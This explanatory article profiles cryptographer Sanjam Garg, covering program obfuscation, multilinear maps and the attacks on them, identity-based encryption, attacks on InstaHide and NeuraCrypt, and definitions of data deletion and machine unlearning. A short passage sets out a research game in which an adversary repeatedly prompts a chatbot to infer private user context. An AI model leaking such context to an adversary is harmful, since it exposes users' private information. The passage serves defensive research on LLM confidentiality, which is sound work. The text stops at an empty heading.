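# Sanjam Garg: a cryptographer's career from program obfuscation to AI watermarking and data deletion

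## Education, posts and the cryptographic ideas behind the work

Sanjam Garg is a cryptographer and an associate professor at the University of California, Berkeley. In 2013 Garg and five co-authors published the first candidate method for hiding how any computer program works while still letting it run. Much of Garg's reputation in the field comes from that paper. Since 2019 Garg has also worked on machine learning, studying what it takes to delete a person's data, ways to check that a text came from an AI model, and, most recently, whether a language model can keep information secret.

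Garg's background in program obfuscation is relevant to questions about AI watermarking and data deletion. People who use a commercial AI model rely on a program they cannot inspect. If the company that runs it promises that it has deleted their records, they cannot check. Cryptographers have long designed systems for people who do not trust one another. They define exactly what an attacker may do and what would count as success, then prove, under a stated assumption, that no efficient attacker succeeds.

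### Education and posts

Garg received a B.Tech in computer science and engineering from the Indian Institute of Technology (IIT) Delhi in 2008, according to IIT Delhi's *Graduates Of Last Decade (GOLD) Award*. The publication list in NTT Research's *Sanjam Garg* starts with papers from his student years. A 2007 paper with Michael LeMay, George Gross and Carl Gunter described an architecture for "attested" metering, in which utility meters can prove which software they run. In 2008 he published a paper with Huzur Saran on an operating system meant to withstand denial-of-service attacks, and another with Raghav Bhaskar and Satyanarayana Lokam on security proofs for digital signatures. Only the signature paper, which appeared at CRYPTO, one of the field's main conferences, is clearly related to his later work.

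Garg then completed a doctorate at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), supervised jointly by Rafail Ostrovsky and Amit Sahai. In a 2021 NTT Research interview, *Dr. Sanjam Garg*, Garg described the two as very different researchers. Ostrovsky had worked on a huge range of topics, and Garg credited that breadth with a better sense of which problems are important. Sahai had "a knack for stating vague ideas more concretely", which Garg tried to pick up. Garg continued to work with both after the degree, studying garbled RAM (a way of running a scrambled program on scrambled memory) with Ostrovsky and the mathematical foundations of program obfuscation with Sahai.

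Garg finished the thesis, *Candidate Multilinear Maps*, in 2013. It extended a paper written with Craig Gentry and Shai Halevi for that year's EUROCRYPT conference. A multilinear map is a mathematical tool that lets anyone multiply hidden values a fixed number of times and test whether the result is zero, without learning anything else. Garg opened the preface to the book version by calling cryptography "black magic" because it enables tasks that seem paradoxical or impossible.

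Garg had moved to IBM Research by the end of July 2013, according to Chin's report for UCLA, *Computer Scientists Develop ‘Mathematical Jigsaw Puzzles’ to Encrypt Software* (2013). The post was a Josef Raviv Memorial Postdoctoral Fellowship at the company's T.J. Watson Research Center. Garg joined the Berkeley faculty in 2014, according to NTT Research (2021). The Org's business directory entry, *Sanjam Garg*, gives the starting month as July of that year, though a directory is weak evidence for the month. Garg was still an assistant professor when IIT Delhi honoured its former student in 2020, and was an associate professor by May 2021.

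That month Garg also became a Senior Scientist in the Cryptography and Information Security Lab of NTT Research, the Silicon Valley research arm of the Japanese telecommunications company NTT. According to The Org, this appointment ended in 2023. In a video for the lab, Garg said that control over data had been widely lost and that advanced cryptography would be central to returning it to consumers. Garg kept the Berkeley post throughout, and the Stanford ISL Colloquium (2026) announced a May 2026 talk by Garg as an associate professor at Berkeley.

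### Honours

The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), the largest professional society in computing, gave Garg its Doctoral Dissertation Award for 2013, which carried $20,000. The citation in ACM's *Sanjam Garg* gives only the thesis title and the nominating university, but ACM's announcement, as reported by Gadgets 360, compared a program protected with Garg's tools to a jigsaw puzzle of encrypted pieces. Each input to the program selects its own set of pieces, and assembling that set reveals the output. A wrong combination reveals nothing. ACM added that reverse-engineering such a program would mean solving problems that could take hundreds of years on the computers of the day. The thesis title makes a more cautious claim with the word "candidate", which in cryptography means a construction that has so far resisted attack but lacks a proof of security from a well-studied assumption.

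Four of Garg's papers have won best-paper awards at leading cryptography conferences. The first, at EUROCRYPT 2013, was for the work on multilinear maps. Cryptographers at Bristol called this work ground-breaking and expected it to matter as much as bilinear pairings, an older tool that can multiply hidden values only once, had in the previous decade (bristolcrypto, 2013). The second award, at CRYPTO 2017, was for a paper with Nico Döttling on identity-based encryption, according to the university FAU in Erlangen. Garg won again at EUROCRYPT 2018 and at the Theory of Cryptography Conference in 2025, according to the biography printed with the conference talk *Can Your LLM Keep a Secret?* (Fairoze, Garg and Lu, 2026). The 2013 obfuscation paper also received a test-of-time award (IEEE Computer Society, *Test of Time 2013 Award*).

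Garg won several prizes for younger researchers while at Berkeley. The National Science Foundation gave Garg an award for new investigators in 2015, and the US Air Force's research office did the same in 2017. *Forbes* put Garg on its "30 Under 30" science list in 2016. In 2020, Garg received a Sloan Research Fellowship, worth $75,000 according to the Sloan Foundation's *Alfred P. Sloan Research Fellowship for Sanjam Garg in Computer Science*.

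### The working ideas of a cryptographer

Most modern cryptographic schemes are secure only under a hardness assumption, an unproved belief that no efficient algorithm solves a given problem. For example, a computer can quickly multiply two large prime numbers, but nobody knows an efficient way for an ordinary computer to recover the primes from their product. Another old assumption, which Garg has used a great deal, concerns powers of a fixed element g in a suitable number system. Computing gᵃ from a is easy. The discrete logarithm problem is to recover a from gᵃ, and the computational Diffie-Hellman problem is to find gᵃᵇ given only gᵃ and gᵇ. Cryptographers believe both are hard on ordinary computers.

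A reduction ties a scheme to its assumption by proving that breaking the scheme would also solve the problem assumed to be hard. Suppose a thief has a program that reads messages encrypted with a scheme built on factoring. The reduction shows how to turn that program into one that factors large numbers, so if nobody can factor them, the thief's program cannot exist. Some reductions turn a fast attack into a slow solver, which weakens the guarantee. Garg's 2008 paper with Bhaskar and Lokam dealt with this loss of speed for signatures that rely on discrete logarithms.

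Much of Garg's work can be seen as an attempt to do more with fewer assumptions. In the 2021 interview with NTT Research, Garg said a key aim was to build far-reaching cryptographic tools while keeping the assumptions behind them to a minimum. Garg asked how far one can go with the "age-old" assumptions that today's public-key encryption relies on.

The digital signature is one of two cryptographic tools that appear throughout the work on AI. It is a string that only the holder of a secret key can produce and that anyone with the matching public key can check. *Zero Knowledge Proofs for the Decentralized Trust Graph*, a set of slides by Garg and Montgomery on networks of trust, uses the example of the statement "Sanjam is a cryptographer", signed by a colleague called Dan. Any reader can confirm that Dan signed it, and nobody else can produce Dan's signature on a different statement.

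Suppose Garg wants to show that several colleagues have signed such statements without revealing which ones. This calls for a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a claim is true and reveals nothing else. Fortune (2024) compared this to a licence scanner that shows a driver is 21 without disclosing the driver's name or address.

Before anyone can prove that a scheme is secure, somebody has to say what "secure" means, and cryptographers usually do so by describing a game against an adversary. Fairoze, Mangaokar and colleagues (2026), in *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models*, with Garg among the authors, set up such a game for a chatbot that holds private information. It runs as follows:

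1. A referee, whom cryptographers call the challenger, picks a model and a private context for it, such as a user's stored memories.
2. The adversary chooses a prompt, and the challenger returns the model's response. They repeat this a fixed number of times.
3. The adversary guesses the answer to a yes-or-no question about the context, for instance whether the user has a certain illness.
4. The adversary wins if the guess is right.

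If both answers are equally likely, a blind guess wins half the time. Cryptographers use the term "advantage" for the amount by which an adversary's chance of winning exceeds one half. A typical cryptographic definition requires every efficient adversary's advantage to be negligible, meaning that as the key length λ grows, the advantage eventually drops below 1/λ, 1/λ², and every other inverse power of λ. This requirement covers even efficient attacks that the designer never thought of, so it is much harder to meet than a test against a list of known attacks.

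### Identity-based encryption and other work outside obfuscation

With ordinary public-key encryption, Alice cannot send Bob an encrypted message until she has obtained his public key and checked that it is his. Identity-based encryption removes that step. An authority publishes a single master public key, and Alice needs only that key and Bob's name or email address. Bob proves his identity to the authority and receives a matching secret key. Cryptographers had known how to do this with pairings since 2001. *Identity-Based Encryption from the Diffie-Hellman Assumption* (CRYPTO 2017), by Döttling and Garg, improved on the assumptions needed. It gave the first constructions that rest on the computational Diffie-Hellman problem without pairings, or on factoring.

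Earlier impossibility results applied only to "black-box" constructions, in which the designer uses the underlying cryptographic tools without looking at their code. Döttling and Garg got around them with garbled circuits, scrambled programs that someone can run on one input to learn the output and nothing more. Their scheme is based on a binary tree with a leaf for every possible name and an ordinary public key at each leaf. The tree is far too big to write down, so the authority publishes only a short fingerprint of it, which serves as the master public key. Bob's secret key contains the fingerprints along the path from the root to his leaf and the decryption key for that leaf.

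Alice knows the root and the name but not the path, so she sends a chain of garbled circuits, one for each step down the tree. Bob runs them in order with the values in his secret key, and the last circuit encrypts Alice's message to the public key at his leaf. The black-box results do not apply because the circuits contain the code of the encryption steps. The scheme is bulky because Alice has to prepare a circuit for every level of the tree. The result matters mainly because it proves that the old assumptions suffice.

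A drawback of identity-based encryption is that a central authority can compute everyone's secret key and so read everyone's messages. In 2018 Garg, Mohammad Hajiabadi, Mohammad Mahmoody and Ahmadreza Rahimi proposed registration-based encryption, in which users make their own keys and register only the public part. Mahmoody later became one of Garg's regular co-authors on machine learning.

Garg's work on secure computation also relies on few assumptions. Secure computation lets several parties compute a joint result, such as the highest of their bids, without revealing their inputs to one another. *Two-Round Multiparty Secure Computation from Minimal Assumptions* (Garg and Srinivasan, 2017) does this in only two rounds of messages. It assumes only a two-round form of oblivious transfer, a protocol in which a receiver obtains one of two items and the sender does not learn which. Earlier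 two-round protocols had required stronger assumptions.

In 2021, Garg, Jaiden Fairoze and three others examined the messaging app Signal's core protocol, which WhatsApp also uses. They found that previous analyses had overlooked parts of its security, and they suggested changes. Fairoze later worked with Garg on AI text and on secrets in language models.

### Outside affiliations and funding

Garg reports both public and commercial funding in recent papers. In *Black-Box Crypto is Useless for Pseudorandom Codes* (2025), written with Gunn and Wang, Garg acknowledged support from the Air Force research office, the Bakar Fund, a J. P. Morgan faculty award and three blockchain organisations: Supra, the Sui Foundation and the Stellar Development Foundation. A blockchain is a public ledger that many computers maintain together, and its users have an interest in proving that a transaction is valid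 without publishing its details.

Garg won a Bakar Fellows Spark Award, which supports Berkeley research with commercial promise, for a faster zkSNARK, according to New India Abroad's *Sanjam Garg wins Bakar Fellows Spark Award*. A zkSNARK is a short zero-knowledge proof that needs no back-and-forth between the two sides. Existing zkSNARKs were slow and used a lot of memory. dblp's bibliography, *Sanjam Garg*, also lists work on keeping blockchain transactions private while they wait for processing, and a protocol for playing poker on a blockchain.

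Garg has declared several affiliations alongside Berkeley. One version of the 2025 paper with Gunn and Wang lists the Exponential Science Foundation. The 2026 talk with Fairoze and Lu lists Carabid, Inc., and the paper on context leakage, dated November 2026, lists zkBricks Inc.

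## Hiding how a program works: the 2013 proposal and what became of it

A company that sells a program has to hand over its code, and a determined buyer can study that code to learn how the program works. Ideally, the company could scramble the code so that the program still ran but the buyer could learn nothing beyond what its outputs reveal. Cryptographers call this black-box obfuscation because it is as if the program were locked inside a box.

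In 2001 Boaz Barak and six co-authors proved that no method can do this for every program. Their counterexample uses two programs. One contains two long random passwords. It outputs the second password when given the first, and zero otherwise. The other takes any program as input, runs it on the first password, and outputs 1 if it returns the second. People who can only type inputs will almost never guess the first password, so they cannot tell the password program from one that always outputs zero. But anyone with a working copy of the password program, however well scrambled, can feed it to the other program and get a 1. Barak and his colleagues then merged the two into a single program that no method can hide. Their result doesn't rule out hiding many ordinary programs in this strong sense.

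### A weaker goal

Barak and colleagues also proposed indistinguishability obfuscation (iO), which their proof does not rule out. The definition treats programs as circuits, meaning fixed networks of AND, OR and NOT gates. As Garg, Gentry and colleagues (2013), in *Candidate Indistinguishability Obfuscation and Functional Encryption for all circuits*, put it, an efficient randomised procedure iO must meet two conditions:

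- The scrambled circuit gives the same output as the original on every input.
- Take any two circuits C₀ and C₁ of the same size that agree on every input, and any efficient test D that outputs 0 or 1. Then |Pr[D(iO(λ, C₀)) = 1] − Pr[D(iO(λ, C₁)) = 1]| ≤ α(λ), where λ is the security parameter and α is negligible.

For example, one program might compute (x + 1)² and another x² + 2x + 1. They take different steps but always give the same result. If someone pads the shorter program to the length of the other and then scrambles one of them, an attacker who knows both formulas can do almost no better than guess at random which one was scrambled.

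This promise is only relative, and an obfuscator may leave a program unchanged if it is already in an obvious standard form. In 2007, Shafi Goldwasser and Guy Rothblum gave a reason to want iO anyway. Suppose another method B hides a program C well, and iO is applied to both B(C) and a copy of C padded to the same length. Both inputs compute the same function, so nobody can tell the results apart, and the obfuscated copy of C must hide whatever B(C) hides. Even so, the only application Garg and colleagues knew of before their own work was removing watermarks from software.

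### Multilinear maps

The 2013 obfuscator relies on the multilinear maps from Garg's thesis. In *Candidate Multilinear Maps from Ideal Lattices* (2013), Garg, Gentry and Halevi hid values inside fractions. The scheme uses polynomials with integer coefficients, but ordinary integers are enough to show the idea. It has a small secret g and a random secret z, and all arithmetic wraps around at a large public number q.

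1. To encode a value, the designer picks a small numerator c that leaves that value as its remainder on division by g. If g were 7, then 3, 10 and 17 would all stand for 3. The encoding at level i is c/zⁱ.
2. Two encodings at the same level have the same denominator, so anyone can add them. The sum (c₁ + c₂)/zⁱ encodes the sum of the hidden values.
3. Multiplying an encoding at level i by one at level j gives c₁c₂/zⁱ⁺ʲ. This encodes the product, at level i + j.
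4. At the top level, κ, anyone can test for zero. The designer publishes the value h·z^κ/g, where h is a moderately large secret. Multiplying it by a top-level encoding c/z^κ cancels z and leaves h·c/g. If the hidden value is zero, g divides c exactly and the result is small compared with q. Otherwise the result is almost certainly large.

The numerators act as noise, and they grow with every operation. Garg, Gentry and Halevi kept them below q^(1/8) and chose h to be around the square root of q, so an encoding of zero gives a test result below q^(3/4). If the numerators exceed their limit, the test stops working. The designer therefore has to fix the number of multiplications in advance, and more multiplications require a larger q and larger encodings.

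The three authors also attacked their own scheme. They had published some low-level encodings of zero so that anyone could make fresh encodings. They found that an attacker could multiply one of these by another encoding below the top level and apply the zero test, which exposes the hidden value multiplied by an unknown but fixed factor. The attack solves several problems that cryptographers consider hard for pairings, but it did not seem to work at the top level, the level their main assumption concerned. They thought it unlikely that anyone could reduce the scheme's security to an established problem and asked for more attempts to break it.

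### From a program to a product of matrices

For obfuscation, Garg and colleagues used a restricted version of the maps, which they called Multilinear Jigsaw Puzzles. Only the person who sets up the system can encode values, so that person doesn't need to publish the encodings of zero that the attack above relies on.

The next step is to turn the program into a multiplication problem. David Barrington had shown in the 1980s how to rewrite a circuit of depth d as a sequence of at most 4ᵈ steps. (The depth is the number of gates on the longest path from input to output.) Each step has two 5×5 matrices, and one input bit determines which is used. To run the program, the user multiplies the selected matrices in order. The product is the identity matrix if the output is 1 and a different fixed matrix if the output is 0. The method only works for shallow circuits, because the bound is about a million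 steps at depth 10 and about a trillion at depth 20.

The obfuscator disguises the matrices with a technique of Joe Kilian's. It picks random invertible matrices R₀, R₁, …, Rₙ and replaces the i-th matrix A with Rᵢ₋₁·A·Rᵢ⁻¹. Neighbouring random matrices cancel in the full product. The obfuscator then encodes every entry of every matrix. The user multiplies the encodings and then runs the zero test.

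An attacker could still misuse these matrices in two ways. The first is to multiply only a stretch of the sequence for two different inputs and compare the results. To prevent this, Garg and colleagues embedded each matrix in a larger one with random numbers along the rest of its diagonal. These numbers drop out only when the user multiplies the whole sequence by special vectors at both ends. The second attack is to treat the same input bit as 0 in one step and 1 in another. To prevent this, they multiplied each matrix by a random factor and added a dummy program of identity matrices with its own random factors. The two sets of factors match only if the user treats every bit consistently. The zero test then checks whether the real program and the dummy give the same result, which they do when the real program outputs 1.

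This hides the program itself because the obfuscator starts from a universal circuit, which takes the description of another circuit as part of its input. The obfuscator fixes the bits that describe the chosen circuit and deletes the matrices those bits do not select.

### Reaching all circuits

Homomorphic encryption, which lets anyone compute on encrypted data without decrypting it, extends the method to deep circuits. The obfuscator encrypts the circuit C under two separate keys and publishes both ciphertexts. A user computes on both ciphertexts with an input x to obtain two encryptions of C(x). The user gives these, with a record of every intermediate bit, to a small obfuscated program that checks the record, then decrypts and outputs the first result. Without the check, a user could use the program to decrypt C itself. Both the check and the decryption are shallow enough for the matrix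 method.

The security proof needs the second ciphertext. The proof starts with an obfuscation of C₀ and turns it into an obfuscation of C₁, which computes the same function. It first changes the second ciphertext to hold C₁, which nobody would notice because the small program never uses the second key. It then replaces the small program with one that decrypts the second result. Both versions always give the same output, so iO hides the switch. The first key is now unused, and repeating the two steps with the keys' roles swapped completes the change to an obfuscation of C₁.

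Garg and colleagues proved this extension secure, assuming that the matrix method and the homomorphic encryption are secure. They had no comparable proof for the matrix method. They assumed that if two ways of fixing some of a program's inputs leave the same function, nobody can tell the two scrambled versions apart, which is close to assuming that the method is secure. They proved that the assumption holds in an idealised model, in which the attacker can combine matrices only in certain ways, but acknowledged that their security argument "clearly has a significant heuristic component".

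### What iO makes possible

The paper's main application was functional encryption, in which a key reveals one function of the encrypted data and nothing else. For instance, a hospital could encrypt its patient records and give a researcher a key that reveals only how many patients have both a certain gene and a certain cancer. Researchers who pool their keys learn only the answers each key gives. Earlier schemes that allowed unlimited keys could do little more than test whether two lists of numbers have a dot product of zero.

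In the new scheme, the hospital encrypts the data x under two public keys and attaches a zero-knowledge proof that both ciphertexts contain the same x. The researcher's key for a function f is an obfuscated program that checks the proof, decrypts one ciphertext and outputs f(x). The program gives the same answer with either secret key, so iO hides which key it contains. But iO applies only to programs that agree on every possible input. The security proof has to use simulated zero-knowledge proofs, and in the known systems this meant that valid proofs of false statements existed, even if nobody could find them. Garg and colleagues designed a variant in which exactly one false statement, fixed in advance, can have a valid proof.

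They also described a use outside cryptography. A developer releasing a trial version can switch off the paid features in the interface and obfuscate the program. Nobody can distinguish the result from an obfuscated version with the code for those features removed, provided the two behave identically and are the same size.

### Attacks and repairs

The zero test was the weak point. When it succeeds, the user also learns the leftover number h·c/g, which depends on the scheme's secrets. Attackers can collect many such numbers and solve for what they want to know. The early "zeroizing" attacks on the 2013 maps generally needed low-level encodings of zero. In a December 2015 talk at the University of Auckland's *Workshop on Lattices and Multilinear Maps*, Jung Hee Cheon described three families of maps as under serious attack: the 2013 maps, an integer-based family by Coron, Lepoint and Tibouchi,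 and one by Gentry, Gorbunov and Halevi.

The obfuscators went unbroken a little longer because they do not publish encodings of zero. According to *Zeroizing Attacks on Indistinguishability Obfuscation over CLT13*, the 2013 obfuscator, when it used the integer-based maps, was first broken for a special class of programs. In these programs, the input bits fall into three groups, one affecting only the early steps, one only the middle steps and one only the late steps.

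In 2016 Eric Miles, Amit Sahai and Mark Zhandry published "annihilation attacks", the first efficient attacks on obfuscators that use the 2013 maps. Sahai had also co-written the 2013 obfuscation paper. They gave two simple programs that compute the same function and showed how to tell their scrambled versions apart, which iO is meant to prevent. The attack applies a carefully chosen polynomial to the leftover numbers from many zero tests. The result is a multiple of the secret g for one program but not the other. They broke several later variants of the design this way.

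Garg helped extend the attack in *Cryptanalysis of Indistinguishability Obfuscations of Circuits over GGH13* (2017), written with Apon, Döttling and others. They identified a property of two matrix programs that is enough for their version of the attack to succeed and that an attacker can check efficiently. They found pairs of natural shallow circuits that have this property after Barrington's conversion, which made the attack harder to dismiss as a problem with specially built matrix programs. They also found examples among the small circuits used to extend obfuscation to all programs, though they described those as somewhat artificial.

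Designers responded with new versions of the maps and with security proofs in models that cover most of the known attacks. In *Obfuscation from Low Noise Multilinear Maps* (2018), Döttling, Garg and three co-authors proposed obfuscators whose maps need to tolerate much less noise, which helps both security and efficiency. None of this work based the maps' security on a standard hardness assumption. In *Cryptanalyses of branching program obfuscations over GGH13 multilinear map*, Cheon, Hhan and colleagues later attacked every existing obfuscator that combined matrix programs with the 2013 maps, at all the recommended parameter settings. Larger parameters might resist their attack but would make an already slow method slower.

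The polynomial-time attacks undercut ACM's claim, as Gadgets 360 reported it, that reverse-engineering could take hundreds of years. They distinguish between two known programs but do not recover the source code of an unknown one, so they do not show that reverse-engineering is easy. However, the claim depended on the underlying problems being hard, and cryptographers no longer believe they are for the maps in Garg's thesis.

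### Two routes from 2020

One way forward was to need less from the maps. From 2016 Huijia Lin worked on reducing the number of multiplications that an obfuscator requires, first to 30 and eventually to 3. The older pairings allow one, so the remaining gap was small. Jain, Lin and Sahai (2020), in *Indistinguishability obfuscation from well-founded assumptions*, closed it. They proved that iO exists if four assumptions hold:

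- Learning with errors: it is hard to solve a system of linear equations when every equation contains a small random error.
- Learning parity with noise, over large prime fields: the same task is hard when most equations are exact and a small fraction are corrupted.
- A very simple pseudorandom generator exists. It stretches n random bits to n^(1+τ) random-looking bits, for some τ > 0, and each output bit depends on only a constant number of input bits.
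- The decision linear assumption, a relative of Diffie-Hellman for groups with pairings, holds.

Each of the four assumptions has to hold in a strong "subexponential" form, against attackers with much more than polynomial time. ACM gave Aayush Jain its 2022 dissertation award for this work. UCLA Samueli's *UCLA Computer Science Alumnus Cracks Decade-Old Code, Wins Top Computing Award* overstated the result by saying that Jain had proved that iO "does, in fact, exist", since the proof depends on the four assumptions. But cryptographers had already studied these assumptions for other reasons, which was not true of those behind the 2013 construction.

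Garg took a different approach with Zvika Brakerski, Nico Döttling and Giulio Malavolta, building obfuscation from homomorphic encryption. Their *Candidate iO from Homomorphic Encryption Schemes* appeared at EUROCRYPT 2020. In a second paper, *Factoring and Pairings Are Not Necessary for IO*, they aimed to rely only on a "circular-secure" form of learning with errors. Circular security means that encryption stays safe even when an attacker sees encryptions of the scheme's own secret keys.

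This approach is attractive because cryptographers know of no way for a quantum computer to break learning with errors, whereas a large one would break pairings, and with them the construction of Jain, Lin and Sahai. However, the circular assumptions are new and much less tested. Cryptographers who studied four lattice-based constructions, including both by Garg and co-authors, found explicit counterexamples to the assumptions behind the other two, by Gay and Pass and by Wee and Wichs. The counterexamples exploit the freedom to choose how a circuit is written. They did not break either obfuscator, but they show that such assumptions need to be stated more carefully. On present evidence, there is a stronger case that the construction of Jain, Lin and Sahai is secure against ordinary computers.

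### Cost and influence

No known version of iO is close to practical use. In 2017 researchers obfuscated a program that checks whether all 32 of its input bits are 1. This took 23.5 minutes and produced an 11.6-gigabyte file, which ran in 77 milliseconds. They estimated that an obfuscated version of AES, the standard cipher, would fill 18 petabytes and take about 272 years to run once. These figures are for older, map-based designs, but the 2020 constructions improved security rather than speed. Garg's recent use of obfuscation has been theoretical. In 2025 Garg, Gunn and Wang proved that even an ideal obfuscator, used as a black box, is not enough to build certain codes for watermarking.

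The 2013 paper's influence has outlasted its original scheme. The Symposium on Foundations of Computer Science (FOCS) gave the paper its test-of-time award in 2023. The award committee credited it with the first candidate for iO, supported by heuristic evidence, and the first significant application of iO (FOCS, 2023). The committee added that researchers had since used iO to achieve many goals they knew no other way to reach.

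NTT Research (2023), where co-author Brent Waters directs the cryptography lab, collected similar views from his colleagues. Elette Boyle recalled that cryptographers had considered program obfuscation "basically" a dead end. Abhishek Jain said they now routinely begin a hard security problem by asking whether obfuscation would solve it, and that the answer is rarely no. These are colleagues' tributes, but a count of papers is consistent with them. The field's main preprint archive gained more papers with "obfuscation" in the title in the six months after the paper went online than in the previous 17 years.

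## The move into machine learning and the meaning of deleting data

Garg's work on machine learning began in 2019 with a paper on adversarial examples, which are inputs altered very slightly so that a classifier gets them wrong. Researchers who proved classifiers robust had assumed an attacker with unlimited computing power, while cryptographers routinely assume a limited one. *Adversarially Robust Learning Could Leverage Computational Hardness* (Garg, Jha and colleagues, 2019) examines whether assuming a limited attacker could make robustness easier to achieve, since there was almost no evidence either way. The paper constructs a learning problem in which every input carries a short digital signature, and a classifier that rejects any input with an invalid one. An attacker who alters an input must then forge a signature, which takes unlimited computing power. This proves that limited attackers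 can be easier to resist. But photographs and road signs do not come with signatures, and the paper leaves open whether the idea helps with practical tasks such as image classification.

That paper is also the best evidence of why Garg moved into the field. When NTT Research asked about future plans in 2021, Garg talked only about cryptography. Garg also worked on data poisoning, in which an attacker plants bad examples in the training data. Somesh Jha, Saeed Mahloujifar and Mohammad Mahmoody, who wrote the 2019 paper with Garg, then joined Garg in attacks on two schemes for keeping training data private.

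### Two broken privacy schemes

Both schemes encode each image so that anyone can train a model on the encoded version without seeing the original. One of them, InstaHide, which had won a Bell Labs Prize, blends several images and flips the signs of random pixels. In *Is Private Learning Possible with Instance Encoding?*, Carlini, Deng and colleagues (2020) proved that no useful encoding can hide everything. An adversary can always find two datasets that differ in a single example and tell their encodings apart more often than by chance. They then took up a public challenge from InstaHide's designers, who had released 5,000 encoded images made from 100 private ones. They trained a neural network to recognise encodings that share a source image, grouped those encodings, and solved for the originals, recovering nearly identical copies of all 100.

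The other scheme passes medical images through a secret neural network with random weights. *NeuraCrypt* (2021) presented it as a way for data owners to publish datasets while keeping them private, and tested it on chest X-rays. Its designers acknowledged that their experiments could not prove privacy, and they too released a challenge. In *NeuraCrypt is not private*, Carlini, Garg and colleagues (2021) matched all 14,643 original images to their encodings in under six hours on one machine. Random guessing would get about one right. This result is narrower than the one on InstaHide, because the attackers already had the originals and only needed to match them to the encodings. But they also recovered the secret transformation, which helps an attacker with any images the owner encodes later.

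### A definition of deletion

European and Californian law give people a right to have their personal data deleted, but neither defines deletion precisely. European law also lets a company keep the results of processing done before a person withdrew consent, and those results may contain much of the original data, as when a machine learning model memorises its training examples. In *Formalizing Data Deletion in the Context of the Right to be Forgotten*, Garg, Goldwasser and Vasudevan (2020) asked how an honest company could tell whether it had really deleted something, and called their answer deletion compliance.

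They assumed honesty because a dishonest company can always keep a secret copy, so in general no company can prove to a user that it has deleted the data. Their definition is meant as a guide for companies that intend to comply. It involves three parties:

- The data collector is the company, including its memory and the procedures it follows.
- The deletion requester sends the collector some data and later asks it to delete all of that data.
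- The environment is everyone else. It may be hostile, and it can tell the requester what to send and when.

The definition compares two runs of this system. In the real run, the requester sends data and then has it deleted. In the ideal run, the requester stays silent throughout. At the end of each run, an observer D examines the collector's memory (its "state") and everything the environment has seen (its "view"), and outputs 0 or 1. The collector is deletion-compliant if, for every efficient environment and requester and every observer,

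|Pr[D(state, view) = 1 in the real run] − Pr[D(state, view) = 1 in the ideal run]| ≤ ε(λ),

where λ is the security parameter and ε is negligible. The observer may have unlimited computing power. A weaker version of the definition allows only efficient observers, and a stronger one requires ε to be zero.

Garg and colleagues restricted the requester so that collectors could meet the standard. Suppose a collector uses a secret key to turn each user's real name into a pseudonym. A user opens a second account under her pseudonym and then deletes the first. The name on the second account still encodes her real name, but the collector cannot know that. Garg and colleagues excluded such cases by barring the requester from sending messages to the environment and requiring it to ask for the deletion of everything it sent. The collector is therefore responsible for the second account only if the user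 asks it to delete that one too.

### When an empty space gives a record away

Erasing a record may not be enough. Suppose a server stores records from Ana, Ben and Carla in order of arrival. Ben asks for deletion, and the server blanks out his record. Anyone who later inspects the memory will find a gap between Ana's record and Carla's, and can tell that a record was deleted and how large it was. If the server keeps each user's files together, the position of the gap may also reveal whose file it was. In the ideal run, Ben never sent anything, so Carla's record comes directly after Ana's. An observer can tell the two memories apart, so the server fails the test.

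A simple fix is to keep the records in alphabetical order and close the gap after every deletion. The memory then contains Ana's record followed by Carla's, whether or not Ben was ever a customer. Cryptographers call such storage history-independent. Under Moni Naor and Vanessa Teague's definition, any two sequences of operations that leave the same contents must produce the same distribution of memory layouts.

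The server also needs to check who is making each request. If anyone who knows Ben's username can look up his record, someone may read it before he deletes it, which could not happen in the ideal run. Garg and colleagues therefore had the collector issue a random string of λ bits with each record and require that string to read or delete it. They proved that a collector with history-independent storage and these random strings meets their definition.

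### Applying the definition to trained models

When a company deletes people's data from its database, it must also deal with any model trained on that data. Machine unlearning means removing the influence of chosen training data from a trained model, ideally without retraining from scratch. Garg and colleagues adopted an existing standard that requires the updated model to have exactly the same distribution as one trained without the deleted record. Retraining always meets this standard, and faster methods exist for some tasks, such as sorting data into clusters.

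They also showed that a company can sometimes keep a model unchanged after deleting a person's data. An algorithm A is ε-differentially private if, for any two datasets x and x′ that differ in one record and any set S of possible outputs, Pr[A(x) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[A(x′) ∈ S]. When ε is small, one person's record hardly changes the result, so there is little to remove from the model.

The timing of training can still reveal a deletion. Suppose the company always computes its results when the thousandth record arrives. If 999 other people have sent data, the requester's record triggers the computation in the real run, but the computation never happens in the ideal run. The collector in the paper therefore chooses its threshold at random between λ + 1 and 2λ. For one deletion, the gap between the two runs is then at most ε + 1/λ, plus a term that shrinks exponentially. The design with retraining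 has the same bound without the ε.

These bounds are weaker than the definition requires, because 1/λ is not negligible. The errors can also add up, to at most k times the error for one person if k people act independently. With λ = 1,000 and 100 deletions, the guarantee for the retraining design allows an error of about 0.1, which is too large to be reassuring.

### Does deletion require secrecy?

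A collector that shows one user's data to another cannot meet the 2020 definition, because the other user will remember the data after it is deleted. The 2020 paper acknowledged this and offered a weaker version for companies that store data with another firm and pass deletion requests on. *Control, Confidentiality, and the Right to be Forgotten* (Cohen, Smith and colleagues, 2022) argued that the definition is still too restrictive. Vasudevan co-wrote both papers.

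The main example is a public bulletin board. If Bob reads a post by Alice, the environment has seen her data, so the real run no longer matches the ideal one. The board therefore breaks the rule even if it removes every trace of the post when Alice asks. No public bulletin board or telephone directory can comply, even though users of such services want others to see what they submit.

Cohen and colleagues proposed "deletion-as-control", which lets a company use a person's data freely until that person asks for deletion. From then on, what the company stores may depend on that data only through its effects on other people. For example, if Bob reposted Alice's post under his own name, the company can keep his copy.

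The formal test replays the messages from everyone except Alice and checks whether the company could plausibly have reached its present state. The company's programs make random choices as they run. The company passes if a different set of random choices would have led to exactly the same memory without Alice, and if those choices look like ordinary random ones, up to a small error. A bulletin board with history-independent storage passes the test.

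Deletion-as-control can be surprisingly lenient with machine learning. If a company trains a model with differential privacy, publishes it and discards the dataset, it can then ignore every deletion request. Even if all the contributors ask for deletion, the original model remains in use at full accuracy, whereas retraining without their data would leave a model no better than one trained on nothing. The people who asked may see this as a loophole. Cohen and colleagues replied that if a person had almost no influence on the model, there is nothing to undo. They also pointed out that privacy law does not cover sufficiently anonymised data, though it is unresolved whether differential privacy meets that legal standard.

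The objection is convincing for services where people publish things. It is much weaker for medical records or private file storage, where users expect secrecy anyway and the 2020 definition gives them a stronger guarantee.

### Checking that a company has unlearned

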